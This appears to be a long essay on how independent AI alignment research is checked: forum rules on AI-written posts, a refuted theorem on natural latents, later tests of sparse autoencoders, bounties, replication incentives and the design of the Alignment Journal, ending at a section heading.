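Chatbots have made it easy to produce something that looks like research. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators told users that pasting in an AI-written essay wouldn't normally meet the site's standards. Users who wrote with AI had to vouch for everything in the result, spend at least one minute on every 50 words, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced this policy fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

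LessWrong replaced most of these rules in March 2026. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a marked block that names the model. They may use a model for light edits, and may include facts and arguments it helped them find if they write them up in their own words. Code is exempt, so David Lorell could presumably post a machine-written Lean proof without a label, but not a machine-written explanation of it. The site scans posts with a detector and automatically rejects those that score too high. It now does this to established users' posts too, and uses a lower threshold than before.

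The rule exists mainly because readers treat a post as its author's testimony. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about a step in an argument isn't helped by learning that a model added the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. Models can also change the meaning of a passage while polishing it. These problems matter a lot in conceptual alignment work, where readers often have little besides the author's judgement to rely on.

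Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his most widely read posts. He dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style and edits the result. Moderators told him that the posts he listed were fine and that the detector had given them a score of zero. Habryka said the limit was somewhere between changing a few separate sentences and rewriting several in a row. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as if they had written every word, but a moderator replied that even users with high karma often judge this badly.

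These rules burden newcomers more than they burden Nanda. First-time writers may not submit any AI-written text, and a new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of marked blocks. That appears to rule out having a model translate a first post, which is hard on a good researcher who writes poor English. The moderators have offered to check borderline cases before publication, but a newcomer may not know about the offer and has no earlier posts as evidence of good faith.

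Another critic argued that people who use AI to do alignment research now have to do good research and also persuade readers to look at it despite the label. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research easily enough for the labour of an expert write-up to matter. Lorell's theorem, which he proved with the help of language models, makes that reply less convincing. But Lorell could explain the result himself and already had readers, whereas someone with a correct machine-written proof and no reputation would find it harder to get people to read it.

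The number of honest posts the filter rejects is hard to estimate. The critic counted about 12 manual rejections for AI writing in six months, compared with 507 accepted posts in February 2026 alone. But the site makes the vast majority of these rejections automatically, so the count is a poor guide to the total.

Even an accurate detector's flags will be wrong more often in some groups than in others. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 600 of 1,000 newcomers' posts are machine-written, it will flag 540 of them and four human posts, so fewer than 1% of the flags will be wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 posts by established users are machine-written, it will flag 45 of them and about ten human posts, so 17% of the flags will be wrong. Moderators therefore have good reason to listen to established users who complain, but a moderator who has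 just seen 540 correct flags may find it hard to believe the four newcomers who were wrongly flagged.

In July, the EA Forum (2026) took a milder approach than rejection and began trying automatic labels based on scores from the AI detector Pangram. It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had used it only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary warnings. Others posted low-effort machine-written text and claimed to have edited it substantially. If the detector misjudges an honest author, their post gets a misleading label but can still be read, which seems better for a newcomer than rejection. The drawback is that readers see more bad posts.

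Neither forum's detector checks whether the research is correct, so a false theorem will pass if the author wrote the text without a chatbot, and a correct theorem may be rejected because a chatbot wrote the text.

### Reading the score

A high score on a post means that users, especially influential ones, wanted to see more like it. It also tends to attract readers, which makes it more likely that someone will find a mistake. A popular technical post that is a year old and has detailed objections with good replies therefore deserves more trust than one posted yesterday with the same score. If all the comments are about whether the topic matters, the score is weak evidence that the result is correct.

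Low karma is hard to interpret without comments. Gordon Seidoh Worley told Shimi's team that his summary of a paper he had already published got little attention, and that he couldn't tell whether people disagreed with it, found it obvious or ignored it for some other reason. Charlie Steiner had never received any feedback on a post he still thought was interesting. A low score counts against a result if it comes with a clear, unanswered refutation, but on its own it may only mean that the post was long, technical or by an unknown author.

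How strongly a lack of objections suggests that a post is correct depends mostly on how many competent people have read it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a proof has a fatal error, and that each competent reader has a 10% chance of finding and reporting such an error. If 30 of them read the proof and nobody objects, the chance of a fatal error falls to about 4%. If only two read it, the chance is still about 45%. Karma doesn't show how many competent people read the proof, because a hundred people can upvote a post after reading only the introduction.

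Authors can supply some of the missing information by naming, with permission, the people who read a draft and stating what each one checked. A stranger would learn more about a proof from a note such as "Two people commented on the introduction, and one worked through the proof" than from the post's score, and the note would take a few seconds to write.

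## Finding and correcting errors after publication

A reader who doubts a published result can rework the proof or rerun the experiment. Readers who checked one theorem found that it was false, and its authors accepted this within days. Others tested a method for looking inside language models and found that it worked roughly as its inventors had reported, but it took researchers more than a year to show that its success meant less than it seemed to.

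### The resampling theorem

The invalid step in John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents was a standalone theorem, which they posted on 21 August 2025 in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It concerns two observations, X and Y, and a summary V. As before, I(V;X|Y) is the information X adds about V when Y is already known, and I(V;Y|X) is the information Y adds when X is already known. If both are small, either observation alone provides nearly all the information about V that the two provide together.

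Resampling replaces V with a new summary, V′, drawn at random from the distribution of V given Y. Once Y is known, X adds no information about V′, so one of the two errors falls to zero. According to the theorem, if both original errors were at most ε, the other error after resampling, I(V′;Y|X), would be at most 9ε.

These errors are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The KL divergence from P to Q is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it measures how badly Q predicts data that come from P. For I(V;X|Y), P is the true distribution and Q is a version of it in which V depends only on Y.

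The proof had three steps:

1. Replace V with a blank most of the time. Blanking it 99.9% of the time makes every error 1,000 times smaller and leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, swap the KL divergence for 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Unlike KL divergence, Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.
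3. Connect the two distributions in question by three hops, each no longer than √(ε/2). The whole distance is then at most 3√(ε/2), which converts back to an error of 9ε.

The second step is wrong. The swap is accurate only when Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome. Blanking makes the differences between P and Q tiny but doesn't change their ratio. Suppose P gives an outcome a 1% chance and Q gives it 0.01%. The KL divergence is 0.036 and the proof's substitute is 0.016, which is too small by a factor of 2.2. Dividing both probabilities by 1,000 makes both numbers about 1,000 times smaller, so the substitute is still too small by a factor of 2.2.

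A pair of smoke alarms, X and Y, gives a simple counterexample to the whole theorem, though its critics used a different one. On any day, both alarms sound with a small probability m, only Y sounds with probability m, and otherwise neither does. V records whether X sounded. X determines V, so I(V;Y|X) is zero. Someone who knows only Y is uncertain about V only when Y sounds, which happens with probability 2m, and X is then equally likely to have sounded or not. I(V;X|Y) is therefore 2m bits, and by the theorem, resampling should produce an error of at most 18m.

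To resample, leave V′ at "silent" when Y is silent and toss a coin when Y sounds. With probability m/2, V′ now records an alarm from X on a day when only Y sounded. Someone who knew only that X was silent would have thought this almost impossible, while someone who also heard Y would have given it a 50% chance. The penalty for that surprise is about log₂(1/m) bits, which has no upper limit as m shrinks. For small m, the new error is roughly (log₂(1/m) + 0.44)/4 times the old one:

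| Probability m | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.6 |
| One in a million | 5.1 |
| One in a trillion | 10.1 |

(The theorem formally requires every combination to have nonzero probability, but giving the missing ones a small enough probability barely changes these figures.) The original errors are averages over a world in which V never records an alarm that X didn't give, while the new error is an average over one in which V′ sometimes does. The theorem's assumptions don't limit how much this can increase the error.

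### How the mistake came to light

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in mid-October 2025, about eight weeks after the post appeared. They were working on natural latents as a Dovetail project and had planned to try for a bounty on the larger theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before the pair started. Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they decided to work through that proof and improve its constant instead. They found the mistake after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

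Reading the proof had not revealed the error. Gillen's first comment on the post called the blanking trick suspiciously powerful but said that everything else made sense to him. He and Harwood later went through the proof and felt confident of each step. They then looked for numerical evidence that the bound of 9 could be lowered, but their program kept producing ratios above 9. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, one of them describes spending a full day looking for a bug before reconsidering the proof. They later confirmed a ratio above 10 with software that calculates to any chosen precision.

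Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and attributed them to numerical error. This is an easy mistake to make when the theorem fails only at extreme probabilities. In the alarm example, the ratio exceeds 9 only when m is below about 2 in 100 billion, where it is reasonable to suspect rounding errors.

The authors quickly set aside a day to investigate and posted updates as they went. They first thought the term they had neglected in the proof might be harmless because it shrinks to zero, but the terms they kept shrink at the same rate, so the neglected term never becomes negligible. They soon accepted the objection, found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, and estimated a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw.

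That estimate was too pessimistic. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had already released *Natural Latents*, a preprint that states its core theorems without using resampling. The preprint describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different concepts. Alice wants a concept that she could work out from Bob's, whatever concepts he uses, as long as his fully explain how two observations are related. Since Bob could use either observation as his concept, hers must be recoverable from each of them separately. The preprint also proves that this condition is sufficient when her own concept explains the relationship. The larger theorem that did depend on resampling also turned out to be true, and Lorell's computer-checked proof of it appeared almost exactly a year after the faulty one.

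### Why a different measure helped

On 31 October 2025, Lorell posted a version of the resampling theorem that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is half the KL divergence from P to M plus half the KL divergence from Q to M. Because M is at least half of P and half of Q, neither P/M nor Q/M can exceed 2, so no single outcome can make the divergence arbitrarily large, which is how the first theorem failed. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure as symmetric and bounded.

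The square root of this measure also obeys the triangle inequality, so the three-hop argument works without the faulty substitution. In the alarm example, the original error is about 0.62m bits by this measure and the resampled error is about 0.56m bits, however small m is. By Lorell's theorem, no error after resampling is more than five times the sum of the three original errors. The third of these is the information that X and Y still share once V is known.

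The repair uses a different measure from the rest of the theory, which uses KL divergence. A result about one measure doesn't automatically hold for the other, and Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to the new measure. One reader objected to choosing a measure for its convenience. KL divergence is asymmetric because it treats one distribution as the truth and the other as a model of it, so a researcher who wants symmetry may be asking a different question.

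Another reader had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples to the new theorem. The program found none, but the reader admitted not having read the code. One part of it rounded every probability below one in 10 billion up to that value, so it could not have found the alarm counterexample to the old theorem either. A quick automated search is worth running, but whoever runs it should check that it covers the extreme cases.

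### The sparse autoencoder case

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a pattern across many neurons and only a few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover these patterns. The five authors listed EleutherAI (a research group that began as an online community), MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research as affiliations, except for Robert Huben, who listed none.

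The autoencoder takes the activity x in one part of a model and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. It then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. Each row of M is a candidate feature. If x has 512 numbers and the autoencoder is twice that wide, it learns 1,024 features.

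To score a feature, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages that activate it and describe it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features from one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of the better ones responded to the letter W. On average, the features scored well above single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. They reported that this advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

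The researchers also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected. In sentences where the model had to work out who received something, they could change its answer by editing fewer features than a standard method needed.

Anthropic corroborated the result almost immediately with a similar study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. The following May, it extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites both studies alongside the work of Cunningham and colleagues, which a leading machine learning conference had published by then. Two teams found interpretable features with the same basic method, which is good evidence that the first team's result wasn't a fluke or a coding error.

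### What the later tests found

Cunningham and colleagues had compared their features with random directions inside a trained model. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues added a control that study lacked, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

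The word "the" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, and the network scrambles it but doesn't necessarily erase it. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to "the", and GPT-4 can easily describe that feature. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that features from random networks tend to be simple ones like this, while those from the middle and later layers of trained models can be more abstract. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against every feature that does well on it. Heap and colleagues changed their paper's title accordingly, from one saying that sparse autoencoders can interpret random transformers to one about the metrics.

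Other studies tested whether the features are the ones a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on part of the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared. A complete list of the model's true features shouldn't depend on the seed. An autoencoder can also reconstruct data fairly well while missing most of its true features. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

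Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes when the prompts differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, and it needs much less compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. Seven of the post's eight authors had helped to release Gemma Scope, a large free collection of autoencoders, the year before. The result is more credible because it counted against their own earlier work.

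In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on tasks where they expected them to help. The autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for spotting misleading patterns in data, but simple alternatives did about as well. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

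The theorem and the autoencoder need different corrections. The alarm example shows that the resampling theorem is false, so the theorem should not be used. Nobody has shown that Cunningham and colleagues misreported their scores, and their description of the method still holds. The problem is the larger claims that readers, and to some extent the paper itself, based on those scores.

| Claim | Later evidence | Standing |
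|---|---|---|
| The features score higher than neurons and several other baselines | Features from random networks score similarly | The measurement stands but proves less |
| The features are the ones the model really uses | Only 30% shared between seeds; 7–9% of known features recovered by three of four designs | Doubtful |
| The features help with practical tasks | Simple probes do as well or better on the tasks tested | Unsupported for those tasks |

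Retracting a paper would be the wrong remedy for an overrated result, since it would also remove a sound measurement. Later papers have to correct the record, and a reader who finds only the original paper will miss them. The failures also don't rule out other uses, as Kantamneni and colleagues say, and researchers have gone on applying autoencoders to tasks such as document search and controlling when a model refuses a request. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists recoverability, interpretability and utility separately in its subtitle, which is a sensible way to keep readers from mistaking success at one for success at the others.

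### Paying for counterexamples

Researchers can invite criticism by offering a bounty, a sum promised in advance for a specific result. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their larger conjecture, that a natural latent containing randomness always implies a deterministic one that is nearly as good. A proof that the error at most doubled or tripled would qualify, and they would use their judgement about anything much weaker. They might also pay part of the sum for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures. In May they set a second problem, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, and again said they might pay part of the bounty for counterexamples.

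The sponsor of such a bounty chooses the question, sets the reward and judges the entries. This causes little trouble when the claim is precise. For example, a single distribution is enough to disprove the claim that "the new error is never more than nine times the old one", and a sponsor who wanted to reject a valid counterexample would have to dispute arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

Some precise claims are harder to refute. The conjecture is only that some good deterministic summary exists, so a counterexample has to show that no deterministic summary is good enough. One entrant proposed a distribution for which seven possible summaries all had errors more than five times that of the original latent, but later found another summary that brought the ratio down to about 2.5. The example had two yes-or-no observations, whose four possible outcomes can be grouped in only 15 ways, so a computer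 could have tried every deterministic summary.

A bounty for disproving a vague claim gives the sponsor too much power to reject submissions. If someone offered $500 for proof that sparse autoencoders are not useful, they could dismiss any negative result by blaming the task, the model or the autoencoder's training. A workable bounty would specify the datasets, the autoencoder and the score to match, and would pay anyone who matched it with a linear probe trained on the same examples. A winning entry would show that the autoencoder was no better than the probe on those datasets, but not whether sparse autoencoders are useful more generally.

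Even a precisely defined bounty can fail to cover the error that matters. Wentworth and Lorell's first bounty covered the conjecture, but Gillen and Harwood refuted a step in a proof of it. The bounty had also closed by then, because its sponsors believed they had solved the problem themselves. A standing offer for the first serious mistake in a published proof would have suited this case better.

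The sums are small for the work involved. If Gillen and Harwood's 20 hours and several days of checking came to 50 hours, $500 would have paid them $10 an hour, and most people who attempt a bounty win nothing. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* reports that its authors spent most of four months on the problem. A bounty of this size mainly advertises the problem. People who enjoy such problems learn exactly what to work on and that someone will read the answer.

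### Why so few people check

Replication means repeating a study, by the same or other methods, to see whether the result holds. Hardly anyone pays independent researchers to do it. Suppose one published proof in five has a fatal flaw and a careful check takes 20 hours. A checker who never missed a flaw would spend an average of 100 hours for each one found, and could report only that the other four proofs seem fine. Such reports are useful to readers but look less impressive on a grant application than a new idea.

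Gillen and Harwood had better reasons than most readers to check the proofs. They wanted practice with them and hoped to improve the result, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, paid for Harwood's part. Readers with less at stake checked much less. The post on the larger theorem reached 127 karma, but one person who wrote a helpful summary in the comments had read only the introductory recap.

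Disappointment also discourages people from publishing a negative result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and his colleagues write that they really wanted autoencoders to outperform the baselines. At first they repeatedly believed promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They eventually decided that a rigorous negative result was a contribution too. Smith and colleagues thought their findings didn't suit a paper and released them as a forum post. That was far better than keeping them private, but a forum post earns less credit in a conventional career.

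Personal ties can discourage public criticism in a small field. A critic may be writing about a friend, a future colleague or someone who advises a funder, and may prefer to send a private message or say nothing. But ties can also help, since a stranger would probably not have spent 20 hours on a specialised proof about natural latents. Researchers who react badly to criticism will hear about fewer of their mistakes. When Gillen and Harwood apologised for bringing bad news, the authors thanked them and joined the search for a repair.

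Funders could pay for the checking directly. Fifty hours at $50 an hour would cost $2,500, or about 0.5% of the $488,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Wentworth's and Lorell's research in 2025. The fee should be the same whatever the checker finds, because paying only for errors would encourage people to exaggerate small ones and give them no financial reason to report that they found no errors in a proof.

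### Correcting the record

How easily readers learn about a mistake depends on where the work appeared.

| | Forum post | Preprint on arXiv | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct it | The author, at any time | The author, by adding a version or withdrawing the paper | The editor, usually after consulting the authors |
| Where critics can object | In comments under the post | Elsewhere, since arXiv has no comment section | In a letter to the journal, or elsewhere |
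| What later readers see | The comments and any note the author adds | The newest version, with older ones still available | A linked correction, or a label marking a retraction |
| Main weakness | No one has to add a note | A critic cannot attach a warning | The process can take months or years |

The forum handled the faulty proof of the resampling theorem well. The objection, the authors' replies and the first attempts at a repair are all on the same page as the proof. The post on the larger theorem now opens with a note that one step was invalid, followed by a link to the new proof. A journal would have had to consult the authors and referees before printing anything comparable.

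Correction notices are sometimes missing or incomplete, though. A copy of the original resampling post on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has no warning at the top, so a reader who skips the comments could take the theorem as proved. The second bounty in the same copy opens with a note from August 2025 that the first bounty's own sponsors had claimed it, but the note doesn't mention that their proof failed. Whoever corrects a result should put the warning above the original claim and then search for every page that relies on it, because nobody else on a forum is responsible for doing so.

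Corrections to preprints spread slowly too. Korznikov and colleagues' paper, released a year after Heap and colleagues' first version, lists that work under its original title. The new title is easy to find on arXiv, but a reader who sees only the reference will get the earlier emphasis. Kantamneni and his colleagues dealt with a similar problem by publishing a second post after better tests changed the conclusions they had drawn from early results posted on the forum. In a summary at the top, they wrote that their results were "now substantially more negative".

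A formal retraction is more visible and harder for an author to avoid, because an editor makes the decision. It works best in clear cases. An editor can retract a paper if its main theorem is false, but has no standard label for a paper when its measurements are right and readers overestimated its importance.

### How many errors remain

Both of these cases involve prominent work that many people wanted to build on. They are good evidence that outsiders can catch serious mistakes, but they don't show how many go uncaught. Suppose readers have publicly refuted ten proofs on a forum. That record is consistent with about one uncaught flawed proof if readers catch 90% of them, or with 40 if they catch 20%.

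A funder could roughly estimate how many flawed proofs go unnoticed by having two teams separately check the same random sample of posts. Suppose the first team finds 12 flawed proofs, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team caught half of those the first team found, so if it catches half of all flawed proofs, there are about 20 in the sample. The teams found 16 between them, so they both missed about four.

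That estimate would be too low if some mistakes are hard for everyone to see. The error in the resampling proof was one such mistake. The proof's authors missed it, and so did Gillen and Harwood when they first went through the proof line by line, so two teams that only read the sample might both have missed it too. At least one of the teams should also test the claims numerically, including at extreme values.

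## Formal peer review and the Alignment Journal

A few people normally agree to review each paper submitted to a journal or conference, whereas work posted on a forum isn't guaranteed any reviewers. Independent alignment researchers can submit their work to journals and conferences, but they often don't.

### Why independent researchers skip formal review

The field partly chose this. The people who launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the site, they said they built a forum instead because it allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review. Review on the forum is faster, but it is less clear that it is more comprehensive.

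Conferences are slow by comparison. AAAI, a large association of AI researchers, set a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 conference. Authors had to submit full papers by 1 August 2025, and final decisions were due on 8 November, 14 weeks later. Leading conferences also reject most submissions. NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 24.52% of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track that year. A paper with a one-in-four chance each time would need four attempts on average, which would take 56 weeks at 14 weeks each. A researcher on a one-year grant would have to apply for the next grant before learning that the paper had been accepted.

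Existing venues may also be a poor fit for alignment papers. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication meant to fill the gap, say that traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature. They think machine learning conferences care too much about short-term gains in model capabilities and rely on rushed reviewers who have little incentive to do the job well. Workshops sometimes support good alignment research, but they filter it poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't count as formal publication. The founders have an interest in criticizing competing venues, and AAAI's alignment track suggests that conferences are becoming more welcoming. Still, a conceptual essay on what an agent is would be hard to place at any of these venues.

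Independent researchers also gain less from waiting for peer review, because they have no promotion at stake. They get the reviewers' comments and perhaps some credibility with a grantmaker, who may already have read the work on a forum.

Some obstacles are administrative. Many conferences handle submissions through the website OpenReview, which activates a new profile automatically if the author has an institutional email address. ALT's *Submission instructions*, for a conference on the theory of machine learning, warn that moderation of other new profiles can take up to two weeks. An independent researcher with neither a profile nor an institutional address therefore had to register by 28 September to be sure of meeting ALT's deadline of 12 October 2026. This is a minor nuisance for people who know about the delay, but someone who works alone is less likely to have a colleague who can warn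 them about it.

ALT also helps unknown authors by hiding names and affiliations from reviewers, although the senior committee member in charge of the paper can see them. More important for theorists, authors must include all their proofs but reviewers may stop reading after page 12, so a theorem can appear in the proceedings without any reviewer having read its whole proof.

### How much an acceptance proves

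Peer reviewers disagree with one another, which critics of forum comments overlook when they compare those comments, as they often do, with an ideal reviewer who reads every line. If two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of only 0.25, the average scores from two separate groups of three reviewers will have a higher correlation, but still only 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each group accepts the top 24.5% of papers, as NeurIPS did, the second group will reject about 52% of the papers that the first accepts, compared with about 75% if it chose at random.

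More reviewers would make the decisions more consistent, but would also require much more work. Raising the correlation between the groups to 0.8 would take 12 reviewers per paper, and the second group would still reject about a third of the first group's choices. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, so each would have had to write almost 13 reviews. The starting figure of 0.25 is only an illustration, and a conference whose reviewers agreed more closely would need fewer of them per paper.

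Reviewers seem to agree more about whether research is sound than about whether it is important. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (Krummel, 2026) tested a system that asks reviewers to score quality and impact separately. In 162 reviews run alongside ordinary journal review, the quality scores were more consistent than the impact scores. The study appeared in a biology journal, and alignment researchers may agree less about quality than biologists do, since their field has fewer settled methods. But the result fits Rohin Shah's expectation that forum reviewers would argue about whether work was worth doing.

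A funder should therefore treat a rejection for lack of importance as weak evidence, even if it comes from a famous conference. A rejection that identifies a false step in a proof is much stronger evidence, because the funder can ask someone to check that step. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of rejection a paper received. ALT, for example, publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts and keeps the rest private.

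### How the Alignment Journal works

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, lead the effort to start the Alignment Journal. Its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, the former LTFF grantee who works on the theory of learning agents. Seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, can see how the editors work but don't normally decide on papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman may also hear complaints against the editors.

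According to the Alignment Journal's scope statement, authors must first post the paper under their own names on arXiv or one of four other repositories. Posting makes the result public quickly, but reviewers can easily find out who wrote the paper, so an unknown author loses the protection that ALT offers. If the paper passes an initial screening, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor to run the review. The Journal also announces the paper publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Authors may suggest reviewers too, but editors typically invite at most one of them.

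Volunteers should help with the shortage of qualified reviewers, since someone who asks to read a paper probably cares about its subject. Some may also volunteer because they are the author's friends or rivals. The founders admit that volunteers will differ from an ordinary pool of reviewers, but argue that the bias is probably smaller than when authors choose their own reviewers. Editors still have to check each volunteer's expertise.

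Reviewers must answer three questions:

- Is the paper correct? Proofs must be right, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and the authors must state serious caveats prominently.
- Does it offer insight? It must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough.
- Is it valuable? For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

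If Krummel's result also holds for the Journal, reviewers will agree least on the third question, which is a good reason to ask it separately. If Lean has already checked a proof, reviewers need only check its formal statement and can then concentrate on insight and value.

The founders call the review semi-confidential. Reviewers are anonymous and their discussion is private during the review, so a junior researcher can criticise a senior one without fear of retaliation. If the editors accept the paper, the Journal publishes the reviewers' names by default. This should discourage careless approval, because reviewers will be publicly linked to any obvious error they miss. It doesn't deter careless rejection, and the founders concede that a reviewer could still unjustly get a good paper rejected and never be named. Because the Journal announces which papers are under review, anyone can infer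 that a paper was rejected or withdrawn if it is never published.

### What a reviewer abstract adds

Each accepted paper also comes with a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment by one of its reviewers (the Journal has since renamed these "review summaries"). The founders want them because an expert may spend days on a paper, and an ordinary journal then reduces what the expert learned to a yes or a no. The reviewer should describe particular weaknesses so that readers can judge them, rather than just call the paper weak. Authors don't have to endorse the assessment, but if they can't get the reviewers or editors to change it, they must either let it be published or withdraw the paper.

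The first examples, from the 2025 proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference, are impressive. Abram Demski submitted a paper on updateless decision theory, one proposed rule for how an agent should choose, and proved that under certain conditions an agent following this rule has no reason to rewrite itself. In his abstract, Demski complains that earlier proofs depended on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warns that the new theorems do too, and that readers hoping for novel mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He also explains why the definition of a fair decision problem could be the paper's more important contribution.

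Another paper presents a mathematical model in which general abilities appear suddenly once an AI system is large enough. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, points out that nothing in the model learns and that it leaves out training. He also doesn't know which parameter values are realistic. A funder who can't follow the algebra could still understand these warnings, and would be much less likely to take the paper as a forecast about real systems.

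Signed assessments could be the Journal's main benefit for grantmakers. When Oliver Habryka was considering Kosoy's grant, an assessment by someone who had read the mathematics would have helped him more than a list of accepted papers. But only accepted papers get an assessment, so funders won't learn from the Journal why a rejected paper failed, and they may need that information more.

### What reviewers earn

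FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge* cites an estimate that researchers in the United States donated $1.5 billion worth of reviewing time in 2020. The Alignment Journal charges neither authors nor readers and pays its reviewers. Its founders first suggested about $500 to $2,000 for each review, and gave one possible scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double that amount if the review is excellent
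- $100 for every week the review arrives before the four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

For a 20-page paper, the basic payment is $100 + 20 × $20 = $500. A reviewer who sends a standard review within three weeks gets another $100, for a total of $600. An excellent review of the same paper within two weeks earns 2 × $500 + $200 = $1,200, and writing the abstract raises this to $1,500. If the review took 20 hours, the time Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood needed to find the flaw in the resampling proof, $600 would be $30 an hour and $1,500 would be $75 an hour.

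Two standard reviews and one of the best kind would cost $2,700, close to the average of about $3,000 a paper that the founders consider reasonable. That is about 7% of an average LTFF grant, which seems a fair price if it persuades people to read closely. Suppose, as before, that a proof has a 50% chance of containing a fatal error. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of finding such an error and none of them does, the chance of an error falls only to 42%. If they read carefully enough to have a 50% chance each, it falls to 11%.

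The scale sensibly rewards quality more than speed, but an editor has to decide what counts as excellent. An editor who hasn't checked the proof may be more impressed by a long, confident report than by a short one from somebody who tested the hard cases. The founders have also considered asking authors and other reviewers for their opinions, but authors will be tempted to mark down anyone who recommends rejection.

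The chance of earning the $300 bonus for the abstract gives reviewers a small incentive to recommend acceptance, because only accepted papers get an abstract. The sum is probably too small to corrupt anyone, but paying a similar bonus for a useful summary of a rejected paper, even one that only the paper's author could read, would remove the problem.

The founders list other risks, including arguments over money and the suspicion that the scheme is another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic funds. Some good reviewers can't accept payment, including most UK AISI staff and foreign graduate students on certain visas. The Journal intends to let reviewers give the money to charity, although the founders expect this to motivate people less. They are willing to stop paying reviewers if it works badly. In October 2026, the Alignment Journal's website said only that the Journal pays reviewers,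 with a bonus for early reviews.

### The trial at ODYSSEY

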